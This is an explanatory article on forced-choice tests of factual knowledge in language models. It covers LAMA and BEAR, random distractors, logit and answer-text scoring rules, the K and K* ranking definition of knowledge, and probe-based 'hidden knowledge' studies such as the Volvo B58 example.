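# Forced-choice tests of factual knowledge in language models: distractors, logit scoring and the effect of the answer set

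## What a forced-choice test of knowledge is and how one is built

A forced-choice test of factual knowledge checks whether a language model scores a true answer above a set of false ones. Each question, called a forced-choice item, has a list of answers that the tester fixes in advance, and exactly one of them must count as the model's choice. The gold answer is the one the test counts as correct, the distractors are the others, and together they form the answer set. Uniform guessing among k options is right 1/k of the time. This rate, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 5% with twenty.

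School exams use the same format, but a tester can score a language model without having it generate any text. The model computes a probability for any text it receives, so the tester can compare the probabilities of the possible answers and take the most probable one as the model's choice.

### Tokens, logits and facts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has about 30,000 of them. For a given stretch of text, a model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a larger number makes that token likelier to come next. This raw score is the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

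$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, and after "The capital of France is" the logits are 5 for "Paris", 4 for "a" and 3 for "located". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41. They are as far apart as the logits because the logarithm of the softmax is the logit minus a constant (here 5.41). For answers one token long, the tester therefore gets the same ranking from logits, probabilities or log-probabilities.

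Many names run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer a after a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the log-probability is a sum:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Each extra token can only lower that sum, so long answers tend to be at a disadvantage. Testers have several competing rules to correct for this.

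The facts usually come from a database as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala). Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is the usual source. *SWORD* (2026) counts about 788 million triples in a copy from September 2024. A template such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]" turns a triple into a sentence.

### From filling blanks to ranking answers

The LAMA probe, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019), set the pattern for the field but offered no answer choices. Each fact became a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranked some 21,000 tokens as fillers. The model counted as knowing the fact if it ranked the fact's object first. On the Wikidata part of the test, BERT-large, the best of six models, ranked the right token first 32.3% of the time, without any training in answering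 questions.

Many words can fill a blank without giving the fact being tested. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in", BERT-large's five likeliest tokens were "Manila", "Philippines", "February", "December" and "Argentina". The sentence allows a month as well as a place. The gold answer, "Philippines", ranked second to "Manila", the country's capital and a reasonable answer. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* (Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. A model may continue "The capital of France is" with "a city of contrasts", which is good English but doesn't show whether the model knows that the capital is Paris.

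Completions like this can bend a measurement in one direction. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, trained a small BERT model further on five successive batches of scientific abstracts and tracked how much it still knew, once by filling blanks and once by ranking a closed list of answers. Blank-filling showed a much larger loss. By the end, the top three fillers for "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The model had taken on the phrasing of abstracts; whether it had also lost "Polish" is a separate question, and the blank cannot separate the two. (This was one small model, and picking from a closed list is easier to begin with, so the closed list may in turn understate the loss.)

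A test can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. LAMA has an item on the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, with the gold answer "Labor". BERT-large ranked "Labour" first, at a log-probability of -1.3, and "Labor" fifth, at -2.9, so the test counts a difference in spelling as a factual error. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, say the Key Problem of the whole field is that one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. They see three ways round it: paying people to grade, letting a model grade, or restricting the answers until a mechanical check is enough. Forced choice is the third of these and the most common in the literature.

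Distractors let a test compare the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of wrong answers in the same model, so no one has to decide how high a probability amounts to knowledge. A simpler test would keep the open question and read off only the probability of the right answer, but it would need such a threshold. Ammar Khodja's group also points out that a model trained on many question-and-answer pairs will give higher probabilities to answers after a question, whether or not it knows more.

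### What was wrong with LAMA's data

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) reviewed LAMA's faults before building a replacement, *BEAR*. Several of these faults lie in the facts LAMA tests rather than in its fill-in-the-blank format.

LAMA allows only single-token answers. Petroni and colleagues chose this rule because generating longer answers brings in extra settings that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. But the rule excludes many answers, and which ones depends on the model. One version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, while another keeps it whole. Of 194 country names, the rule excludes 32% for the first version and 88% for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. A comparison of several models can use only the names that are a single token in all of them.

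The answers were also lopsided. In the relation that links a place to its continent, 72% of the gold answers are "Antarctica", because a random draw from Wikidata brings up many small islands near the Antarctic coast. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would score well without knowing where any of the places are. Petroni and colleagues had measured this effect with a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they occur as answers to the relation in the test data. It scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, about two thirds of BERT-large's score.

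LAMA also marked some true answers wrong. In its item on the neighbours of Germany, "Poland" is the correct answer and "Denmark" counts as an error. Petroni and colleagues did remove other correct objects from the ranking where their data listed them, but it is hard to say how many true answers were still marked wrong. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 LAMA items by hand and found that 35% had more than one right answer within BERT's vocabulary, though the removal would have prevented false errors on some of these.

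### BEAR and the capital of Uganda

Wiland and colleagues keep the triples and templates but remove the blank. For each item, they write one complete statement per option, compute the log-likelihood (or log-probability) the model assigns to each statement, and take the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. This allows answers of any length. Models like BERT, which predict hidden words in the middle of a text, don't directly produce a score for a whole sentence, so the test hides each token in turn and adds up their log-likelihoods. This puts their scores on the same scale as those of models that predict the next word.

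Their worked example asks for the capital of Uganda and offers the capitals of Bhutan, Argentina and Brunei as distractors. The last column is a softmax over the scores of these four answers only.

| Statement | Log-likelihood | Share among the four |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | -6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | -7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | -8.4 | 7% |
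| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | -9.8 | 2% |

Kampala has the highest score, so the model gets the item right. Its score of -6.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.002, which is low because it covers the whole sentence, including the words "The capital of Uganda is". Those words appear in all four statements, so they cancel out of the comparison. The 65% is Kampala's share of the probability when the answer has to be one of these four, not how often the model would write "Kampala" if it could give any answer. Accuracy ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 would have counted as much as this lead of 0.9.

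Most of the work of building BEAR went into choosing relations. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 234 relations from an earlier dataset and removed two thirds. They removed "residence" because people move, which would give an unfair advantage to a model with training data from the right year. They removed "made from material" because Wikidata tends to list only a few main materials, so a correct answer could appear as a distractor. They removed "country" because it connects ships, events, websites and many other things to a state, and no template fits them all. They also removed subjects that reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its manufacturer. BEAR excludes relations that have several true answers for one subject, such as "shares a border with".

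The result has 7,731 items in 60 relations. In 46 of these, several subjects share an answer and an item offers about 23 options on average. In the other 14, every subject has its own answer and each item offers 60 options. Chance level over the whole set is 4.7%. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model that always picks the same one scores no better than chance. This balance also makes it possible to see which answers a model favours by averaging its shares over all the subjects. Ploner and colleagues did this for the continent relation and found that a small RoBERTa model leaned towards South America and Antarctica, and GPT-2 towards Europe.

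The 22 models in the original study scored between 11.4% and 66.9% on BEAR. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) still uses BEAR and reports 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. All of these models are small by present standards. The method needs log-probabilities, which many companies that sell access to larger models do not expose, as Biderman and colleagues complain.

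Some errors remain after this curation. In a hand check of 100 items from BEAR's larger and less filtered version, 11% had more than one right answer among the options. The answer key for one item gives "Ronaldo represents Brazil", meaning the Brazilian striker, and counts "Portugal" as wrong. Phrasing also affects scores. A small BERT model got 63% of the items on capitals right with the template "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". BEAR therefore uses three templates per relation and reports the average.

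### A recipe with random distractors

Few testers can take that much care over relations. For a new body of facts, an easier alternative is to draw the distractors at random, using a short procedure.

1. Take a fact from the database, together with a template. The database then settles the gold answer, independently of any model. It is worth choosing the facts so that each object is the gold answer about equally often, because random distractors do not cure a lopsided set. A distractor has to differ from the gold answer, so if "Antarctica" is correct in 72% of the items, a model that takes it whenever it is on offer still scores at least 72%, whatever stands beside it.

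2. Draw objects of the same type from other facts. The collection to draw from is the candidate pool, for instance every capital in the database. Drawing from the same relation secures that each option fits the sentence, so that the model cannot succeed merely by spotting the one city in a list of months. The number varies a good deal. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) presents a question generator that takes three distractors from other facts with the same relation, while *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) samples up to 50. Using the whole pool is rarely practical, since every option costs a computation. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, estimated that scoring about 41,000 candidates for each of 93,000 questions in BEAR's manner would take some 330 days on one graphics card,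 and that was with the smallest GPT-2.

3. Remove the objects known to be true. *SWORD* looks up each randomly altered triple in Wikidata and draws again until the triple is absent. Ammar Khodja and colleagues also exclude any object that shares a name with the gold answer, which would otherwise set two identical strings against each other. This step secures that a wrong choice really is wrong, but only as far as the database is complete. A true fact that nobody has entered will slip through as a distractor.

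4. Shuffle the options. If the model sees them as a lettered list, some models favour certain positions, and a gold answer that always stood first would gain or lose by it. If the model scores every answer separately, the order cannot affect the scores, though shuffling still stops a program that resolves ties in favour of the first entry from handing them all to the gold answer.

5. Score every option with the same model, the same template and the same rule. Whatever is awkward about the question then weighs on all the options, if not always equally.

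6. Take the option with the highest score. This forces a definite answer out of the model and removes any need to interpret its wording. Some testers keep the margin as well: *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) reports the average log-probability per token of the gold answer minus that of a sampled distractor, which is positive when the gold answer wins.

7. Average over the items. With N items, accuracy is the share in which the highest-scoring option is the gold answer:

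$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{a \in A_n} s(a) = g_n\right]$$

Here A is the answer set of an item, s(a) is the score of an option, g is the gold answer, and the bracket equals 1 if its two sides agree and 0 otherwise. A single item is very weak evidence of knowledge, because a blind guess among four options is right one time in four. Over 100 such items, a guesser's accuracy typically differs from 25% by about four percentage points. Over as many items as BEAR has, it differs by about half a point.

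## Knowledge defined as ranking true answers above false ones

A score well above chance shows that a model has some information about the facts in a test. Whether that information counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined, and most testers don't define it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that suits forced choice, in which a model knows a fact to the degree that it scores the true answers above the plausible false ones.

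### K and K*

Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The definition needs the various ways of asking for it, the true answers in all their wordings ("Paris", "the city of Paris"), and the plausible false answers, meaning names of the same type, here other cities. Each true answer forms a pair with each false one. For one wording q of the question, K is the share of pairs in which the true answer a scores higher than the false answer ã:

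$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs and S is the scoring method. The bracket equals 1 only if the inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. The full K averages over all wordings Q of the question, and K* is the all-or-nothing version:

$$K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} K_q \qquad\qquad K^* = \mathbf{1}\left[K = 1\right]$$

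Random scores give a K of 0.5 on average. With a single true answer, K for one wording is the share of distractors that the gold answer beats, and the model gets a forced-choice item right exactly when that share is 100%. If the gold answer comes second among 20 options, the model gets the item wrong, but K is 18/19, or about 0.95. This is also the chance that the model would have got the item right if the only options had been the gold answer and one randomly chosen distractor.

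Gekhman and colleagues deliberately leave the scoring method S unspecified. They argue that a single written answer is a poor guide to what a model knows, because it varies with the phrasing of the question and the procedure for picking tokens. For example, taking the most likely token at every step can miss the most likely answer. Answers can be scored in many ways, such as by the probability of an answer's text or by the model's reply when asked whether the answer is right, and these scores may disagree. K therefore always depends on both the model and the scoring method.

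K* also depends on which answers are in the set. Removing a false answer can change K* from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Random names make the test too easy because the possible answers to "Who is X married to?" include some 8.2 billion people, nearly all of them obviously wrong. *Inside-Out* therefore takes its false answers from the model's own output. The set excludes meaningless strings such as "#%", but a longer version of the definition sets K to 0 for a question if such a string outscores a plausible answer.

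### The Volvo B58

One of their questions reads "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. For Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, the set has two true answers and four false ones, which makes eight pairs. Four methods score them:

- the probability of the answer's text after the question;
- the same probability averaged per token (as a geometric mean), so that long answers don't suffer;
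- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when it sees the question with that answer and must reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that someone trains to predict from a model's hidden state whether an answer is correct. The hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes on the way to its output.

| Answer | Probability | Per token | P(True) | Probe |
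|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (true) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (true) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Under plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every false answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last. Averaging per token raises "BMW Group" to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, which puts one more pair in the wrong order. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three false answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two. The tie doesn't count as a correct ranking. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

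So K for the same model on the same question ranges from 0.25 to 1, depending on the method. K depends just as much on the answer set. If the set contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would give a K of 1.

The probe's scores are meant as probabilities that an answer is correct, but the highest in its column is 0.465. A cut-off of one half would therefore reject all six answers, including both true ones. K does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

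### A thousand answers per question

The Volvo question comes from Gekhman and colleagues' study of what they call hidden knowledge. They call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may also use the computations inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

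The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The facts came from Wikidata and covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. The study left out capitals, because there are only about 200 to guess from, and birthplaces, because a city and a country can both be right.

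For every question, the model generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more from its own probabilities. In 64% of questions the gold answer never appeared, and the researchers added it by hand. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Its accuracy, estimated from a hand check of 1,080 answers, was above 99%. The researchers used a model for this because exact string matching would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. K* is especially sensitive to labelling errors because one wrong label can flip it.

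The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question supplied that correct answer and one wrong answer that the model had also produced. Training on whatever the model gets right and wrong could produce a probe that only detects which questions the model can answer, which would be little help in ranking several answers to one question.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external method in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models and four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method every time, so asking the model about each answer recovered part of what the text probabilities missed.

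In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every false one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The paper also gives a narrower figure of 7.2%, for questions where K* was 1, no sampled answer was correct in any wording, and the model gave the gold answer a probability below 0.01. The Volvo question would count only towards the 9%, because Gemma wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The probability condition can exclude very few questions on its own, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 times. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore probably comes from questions where the model wrote a correct answer in other words.

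The study also measured how much choosing answers by this ranking improves accuracy. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the gold answer to the list raised it to 32.0%. The last figure is in effect a forced-choice score, with the model's own wrong answers as distractors.

### How hidden is it?

The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but the study tried only three. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on which external methods are tried. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from given premises. Its logit for "YES" was always higher than its logit for "NO", so it answered "YES" every time and had an accuracy of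 exactly 50%. Yet the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of valid-invalid pairs. A probe reached 96%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore in the output logits, and moving the cut-off alone raised the small model's accuracy to 81%.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because K uses no cut-off and P(True) already ranks answers by the difference between two logits. The tasks also differ a good deal, since Villuri's group used artificial logic problems and Gekhman's used obscure facts. But the later paper does give a reason to distrust the P(True) prompt, which asks the model to answer with letters. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, one order of the options almost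 reversed a larger model's ranking, with only 3% of pairs right. A better prompt might narrow the gap, so "hidden" can only mean hidden from the methods tried so far.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which a model rejected its own correct answer or endorsed its own wrong one. Probes trained on correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers highest, for film facts as well as for mathematics. Such a probe seems to detect whether the model endorses an answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. This doesn't invalidate a high K, because K scores pairs against the true labels, but it weakens the case for a separate internal record of what is true.

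Another worry about probes is that they can exploit a question's difficulty when predicting whether a model will answer it correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that hidden states from a different model predict this about as well as the model's own, largely because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. However, on factual questions where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. The worry applies less to K, which requires a probe to order several answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty doesn't help with that.

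*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account that needs no access to hidden states. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it after reading the Wikipedia passage that precedes it, and as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it. On this account, knowledge that looks hidden may be hard to recall in one context and easy in another. The 1,000 failed attempts in *Inside-Out* all used the same prompt, so they don't rule this out.

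### Elimination, fame and narrow leads

Under a ranking definition, a model can count as knowing a fact when it has only learned that the other answers are false. Someone who has never connected Kampala with Uganda can still get BEAR's item right by knowing where the other three capitals are. A model may do the same without any reasoning, because if it links Thimphu firmly to Bhutan, "Thimphu" will score low in a sentence about Uganda. K and K* are then both 1. Gekhman and colleagues accept that knowing an answer is wrong differs from knowing the right one. They argue that ordering all the candidates for one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact itself than judging single statements. That is convincing only if some of the wrong candidates are hard for the model to rule out. Entebbe and Jinja, two other Ugandan cities, would make a harder test than three foreign capitals.

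Elimination can also stop halfway. Suppose a question has one true answer and nine false ones, and the model can rule out seven of these but orders the remaining three answers at random. The true answer beats the seven every time and each of the other two half the time, so K averages 8/9, or 0.89. K* is 1 only a third of the time. A K of 0.89 sounds like near-complete knowledge, but this model cannot tell which of three answers is right. K is useful as a measure of partial knowledge and misleading as a grade for knowing the answer. (How far such a model's accuracy depends on the number of distractors is a matter for a later section.)

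Now take a model that ignores the question and simply scores famous names higher. If the true answer happens to be the most famous one, K is 1. A single question cannot expose this, but a balanced set like BEAR can, for K as well as for accuracy. Let n questions share the same n answers, with each answer true exactly once. The model puts the answers in the same order every time, and a true answer in place r beats n − r of the n − 1 others. The average K is

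$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{n-r}{n-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is what random scores would give. In a lopsided set the preference pays off, as it did for "Antarctica" in LAMA. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out relations such as a person's profession, where a common value is a good guess. Their way of collecting false answers helps as well, because a model's favourite names are likely to be among its own samples.

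Balance helps less when the misleading association comes from the question itself, as when "B58" suggests BMW. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models can produce such wrong answers through nearly the same internal steps as correct recall, and that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. If so, a probe offers limited protection against these errors. The Volvo question is a counterexample, since the probe ranked "BMW" second from last, but it is only one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

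K gives a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one. The probe scored "Volvo" above "BMW Group" by 0.080 to 0.065, and this pair counts as much as "Volvo Buses" over "Stellantis", at 0.465 to 0.002. If a narrow lead is an accident of phrasing, averaging over several wordings of the question should reveal it. A pair ranked correctly in six wordings out of ten contributes 0.6 to K, and K* drops to 0. To save computation, however, the study used only one wording per question, so some of its perfect rankings may depend on that wording.

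A lead can also be narrow but stable, and it's less clear that this falls short of knowledge. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) describes a student, Kate, who has revised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death many times. She panics in the exam, feels that she is guessing and writes "1603", which is correct. On a university campus, 87% of 30 people said that Kate knew the date, while only 37% of another 30 said that she believed it. So ordinary speakers don't always require confidence to say that someone knows something. But Kate's hours of revision probably influenced their answers, and a small difference between two scores comes with no such history.

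### Is ranking weaker than knowing?

One objection is that a model can rank the right answer first without knowing it in a fuller sense. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models, and some of these require much more than a ranking. One requires the model to believe a true statement, to believe everything that follows from it and to believe nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B failed this for "Platypuses are mammals" because it agreed with the statement but also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Another definition requires a justification, and the same model passed because it could explain step by step why the platypus counts as a mammal despite its unusual traits. K tests for neither consistency nor justification. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they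 leave out related facts, so a model could "know" that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that it is in France.

There is no agreed definition of knowledge by which to judge K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis has won wide acceptance. Fierro's group also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

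The best reply to the objection is that ordinary knowledge also depends on the alternatives. Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, imagines a goldfinch in a garden. Almost anyone can know whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, but it may take an expert to know whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. Only the false answer differs between the two questions. Schaffer concludes that people always know something as the answer to a question, and that all questions are multiple-choice, whether or not anyone lists the options. This is close to the view of Fierro and colleagues, whose condition for belief is high confidence in a statement relative to the other values it could take.

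Schaffer's view helps explain the varying results for the B58. On this view, Gemma knows that the maker is Volvo rather than Stellantis, but not that it is Volvo rather than BMW, judging by the probability of its answers. *Alternative questions and knowledge attributions* disagrees, arguing that the subject in Schaffer's problem cases knows only a partial answer. Someone who can exclude the raven has narrowed down the possibilities without establishing that the bird is a goldfinch. On either view, a report that a model knows a fact is incomplete unless it names the false answers.

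Schaffer's argument doesn't address the platypus example, because inconsistency between answers to different questions is a separate failing. A tester can check for it by adding items on the related facts and giving credit only when the model gets all of them right. Calderon and colleagues do part of this by asking for each fact in both directions. For example, a model is asked to name the venue of a band's first concert, and also to name the band when given the venue.

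## Scoring the text of each answer by its probability

In answer-text scoring, the model receives a question without the list of options, and the tester ranks the answers by the probability the model gives each one as a continuation. Many papers call this cloze scoring. BEAR scores its statements this way, and so did two of the four methods in the Volvo example. The main alternative is letter scoring, in which the model sees a lettered list and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. Answer-text scoring requires the tester to decide how to treat long names, rare names and names with common synonyms, and this decision can change a model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

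### Logits, and why they can't simply be added

When every option is a single token, the tester can use maximum-logit scoring, which picks the option with the highest logit. This is also the most probable option, as in the earlier example with "Paris", because each option's log-probability is its logit minus a constant, the normaliser. The options share this constant because they are all candidates for the same position in the text.

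An answer of several tokens takes several steps, and each step has its own normaliser:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_t \left( z_{t,a_t} - \log \sum_j e^{z_{t,j}} \right)$$

After the first token, the options no longer have the same preceding text, so their normalisers differ and don't cancel. Suppose the second token of one name has a logit of 6 where the normaliser is 6.1, and the second token of another has a logit of 8 where the normaliser is 10. The log-probabilities are -0.1 and -2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.14, so the raw logits put the two tokens in the wrong order. Logits also have no fixed zero, so adding 100 to every logit at one step leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The tester has to convert the logits at each step into log-probabilities before adding them.

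Each option needs only one run of the model, as Biderman and colleagues explain. The tester appends the option to the question, and the model outputs logits for every position at once. If the tester is already scoring a longer option, one-token options need no extra runs, because their log-probabilities are in the output for the position right after the question.

A space at the end of the question can distort an answer's score. Most models have one token for "Paris" with a space in front and another for "Paris" without it. If the question already ends in a space, the answer has to begin with the token without one, which is rarer in running text. Biderman and colleagues' testing software, lm-eval, therefore moves the space from the end of the question to the start of each answer.

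### Sum, mean and PMI

The sum of these log-probabilities favours short answers. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a set of university mathematics questions, give the example of "(0,0)" and "no stationary points", two options for the same question. The first is shorter, which has nothing to do with whether it is right. Two common alternatives to the sum are the mean per token and a subtraction known as PMI, for pointwise mutual information:

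$$S_{\text{mean}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{n_a} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{PMI}}(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid u)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and u is a neutral prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". PMI measures how much the question raises the log-probability of the answer. Some testers divide by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, so that the score doesn't depend on how a model splits words.

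The rules can disagree. Take one answer with three tokens at -1 each and another with a single token at -2:

| Rule | Three tokens at -1 | One token at -2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | -3 | -2 | one token |
| Mean per token | -1 | -2 | three tokens |
| PMI, if the neutral prompt gives -10 and -4 | 7 | 2 | three tokens |
| PMI, if the neutral prompt gives -6 and -8 | 3 | 6 | one token |

The one-token answer is 2.7 times as probable as the other, so it scores higher under the sum. It scores lower under the mean because its only token is less predictable than the other answer's tokens are on average. PMI can favor either answer, since it also depends on how probable each answer is without the question.

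The mean is also biased, towards names whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first. Suppose "Buenos" has a log-probability of -6 and "Aires" after it has -0.02. The mean is -3.01, higher than "Lima" at -4, although the model is more than seven times as likely to write "Lima". The mean often works anyway, and *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) suggests this is because length is a proxy for rarity. Vocabularies tend to contain tokens of roughly equal frequency, so a name with many tokens is usually a rare one. If so, dividing by length is a crude version of PMI.

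Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters can raise a model's score by accident. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, noticed that it slightly raised some models' scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The division favors "yes" because it has one more character than "no", and about 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes". For example, with log-probabilities of -0.9 for "yes" and -0.7 for "no", "no" is ahead, but dividing by three and two gives -0.30 and -0.35, which puts "yes" ahead.

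### Answers that begin alike

A tester could save work by scoring only the first token of each answer, but "New York" and "New Delhi" would then tie because both begin with "New". The first token's probability is also only an upper limit on the probability of the whole answer. If "New" has a probability of 0.4 and "Mumbai" has 0.3, "New York" scores higher than "Mumbai", even though nearly all of the 0.4 may belong to "New Delhi".

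Scoring the full names solves this, since the probability of "New" cancels and only "York" and "Delhi" are compared. It doesn't help when one whole answer is the beginning of another, as with the countries "Guinea" and "Guinea-Bissau". The probability of "Guinea-Bissau" is that of "Guinea" multiplied by the probability of the rest, so under the sum the longer name can never score higher. For the same reason, "Volvo Buses" could never have outscored "Volvo" by plain probability. Scoring an end mark, such as a full stop, as part of every answer fixes this, because the score for "Guinea" is then the probability that the answer ends there. BEAR's statements already include an end mark because they are whole sentences.

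### Several names for one answer

The probabilities of all the texts a model could write add up to one, so different names for the same thing take probability from one another. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition. In their main example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than "Puddle". Factual tests have the same problem. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it, even though the model's knowledge was the same both times.

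Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, state what a fair comparison would use. Each option should receive the probability of all its names together:

$$P(G_a \mid q) = \sum_{z \in G_a} P(z \mid q)$$

where G is the set of texts that mean the same as answer a. For most questions nobody can list them all. A test built from Wikidata can get some of the way, since the database records alternative names for many entities. The names need end marks here too, because the probability of "United States" otherwise includes that of "United States of America", and the sum would count it twice.

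Without such a list, the tester can at least check whether competition could have changed the result. The most that unlisted names can add to the second-best option is all the probability that falls outside the answer set A. The chosen answer is therefore safe if this remainder is smaller than the gap between the best option and the second best:

$$1 - \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid q) \;<\; P(a_1 \mid q) - P(a_2 \mid q)$$

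If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them. Even if all of the remainder belonged to other words for "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

The check is of limited use for answer-text scoring. The gap can't exceed the total probability of the options, so the condition can be met only if they hold more than half of all probability. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the options held only a few per cent when the prompt did not include them. Competition could therefore have affected almost any item, and the check can't show whether it did.

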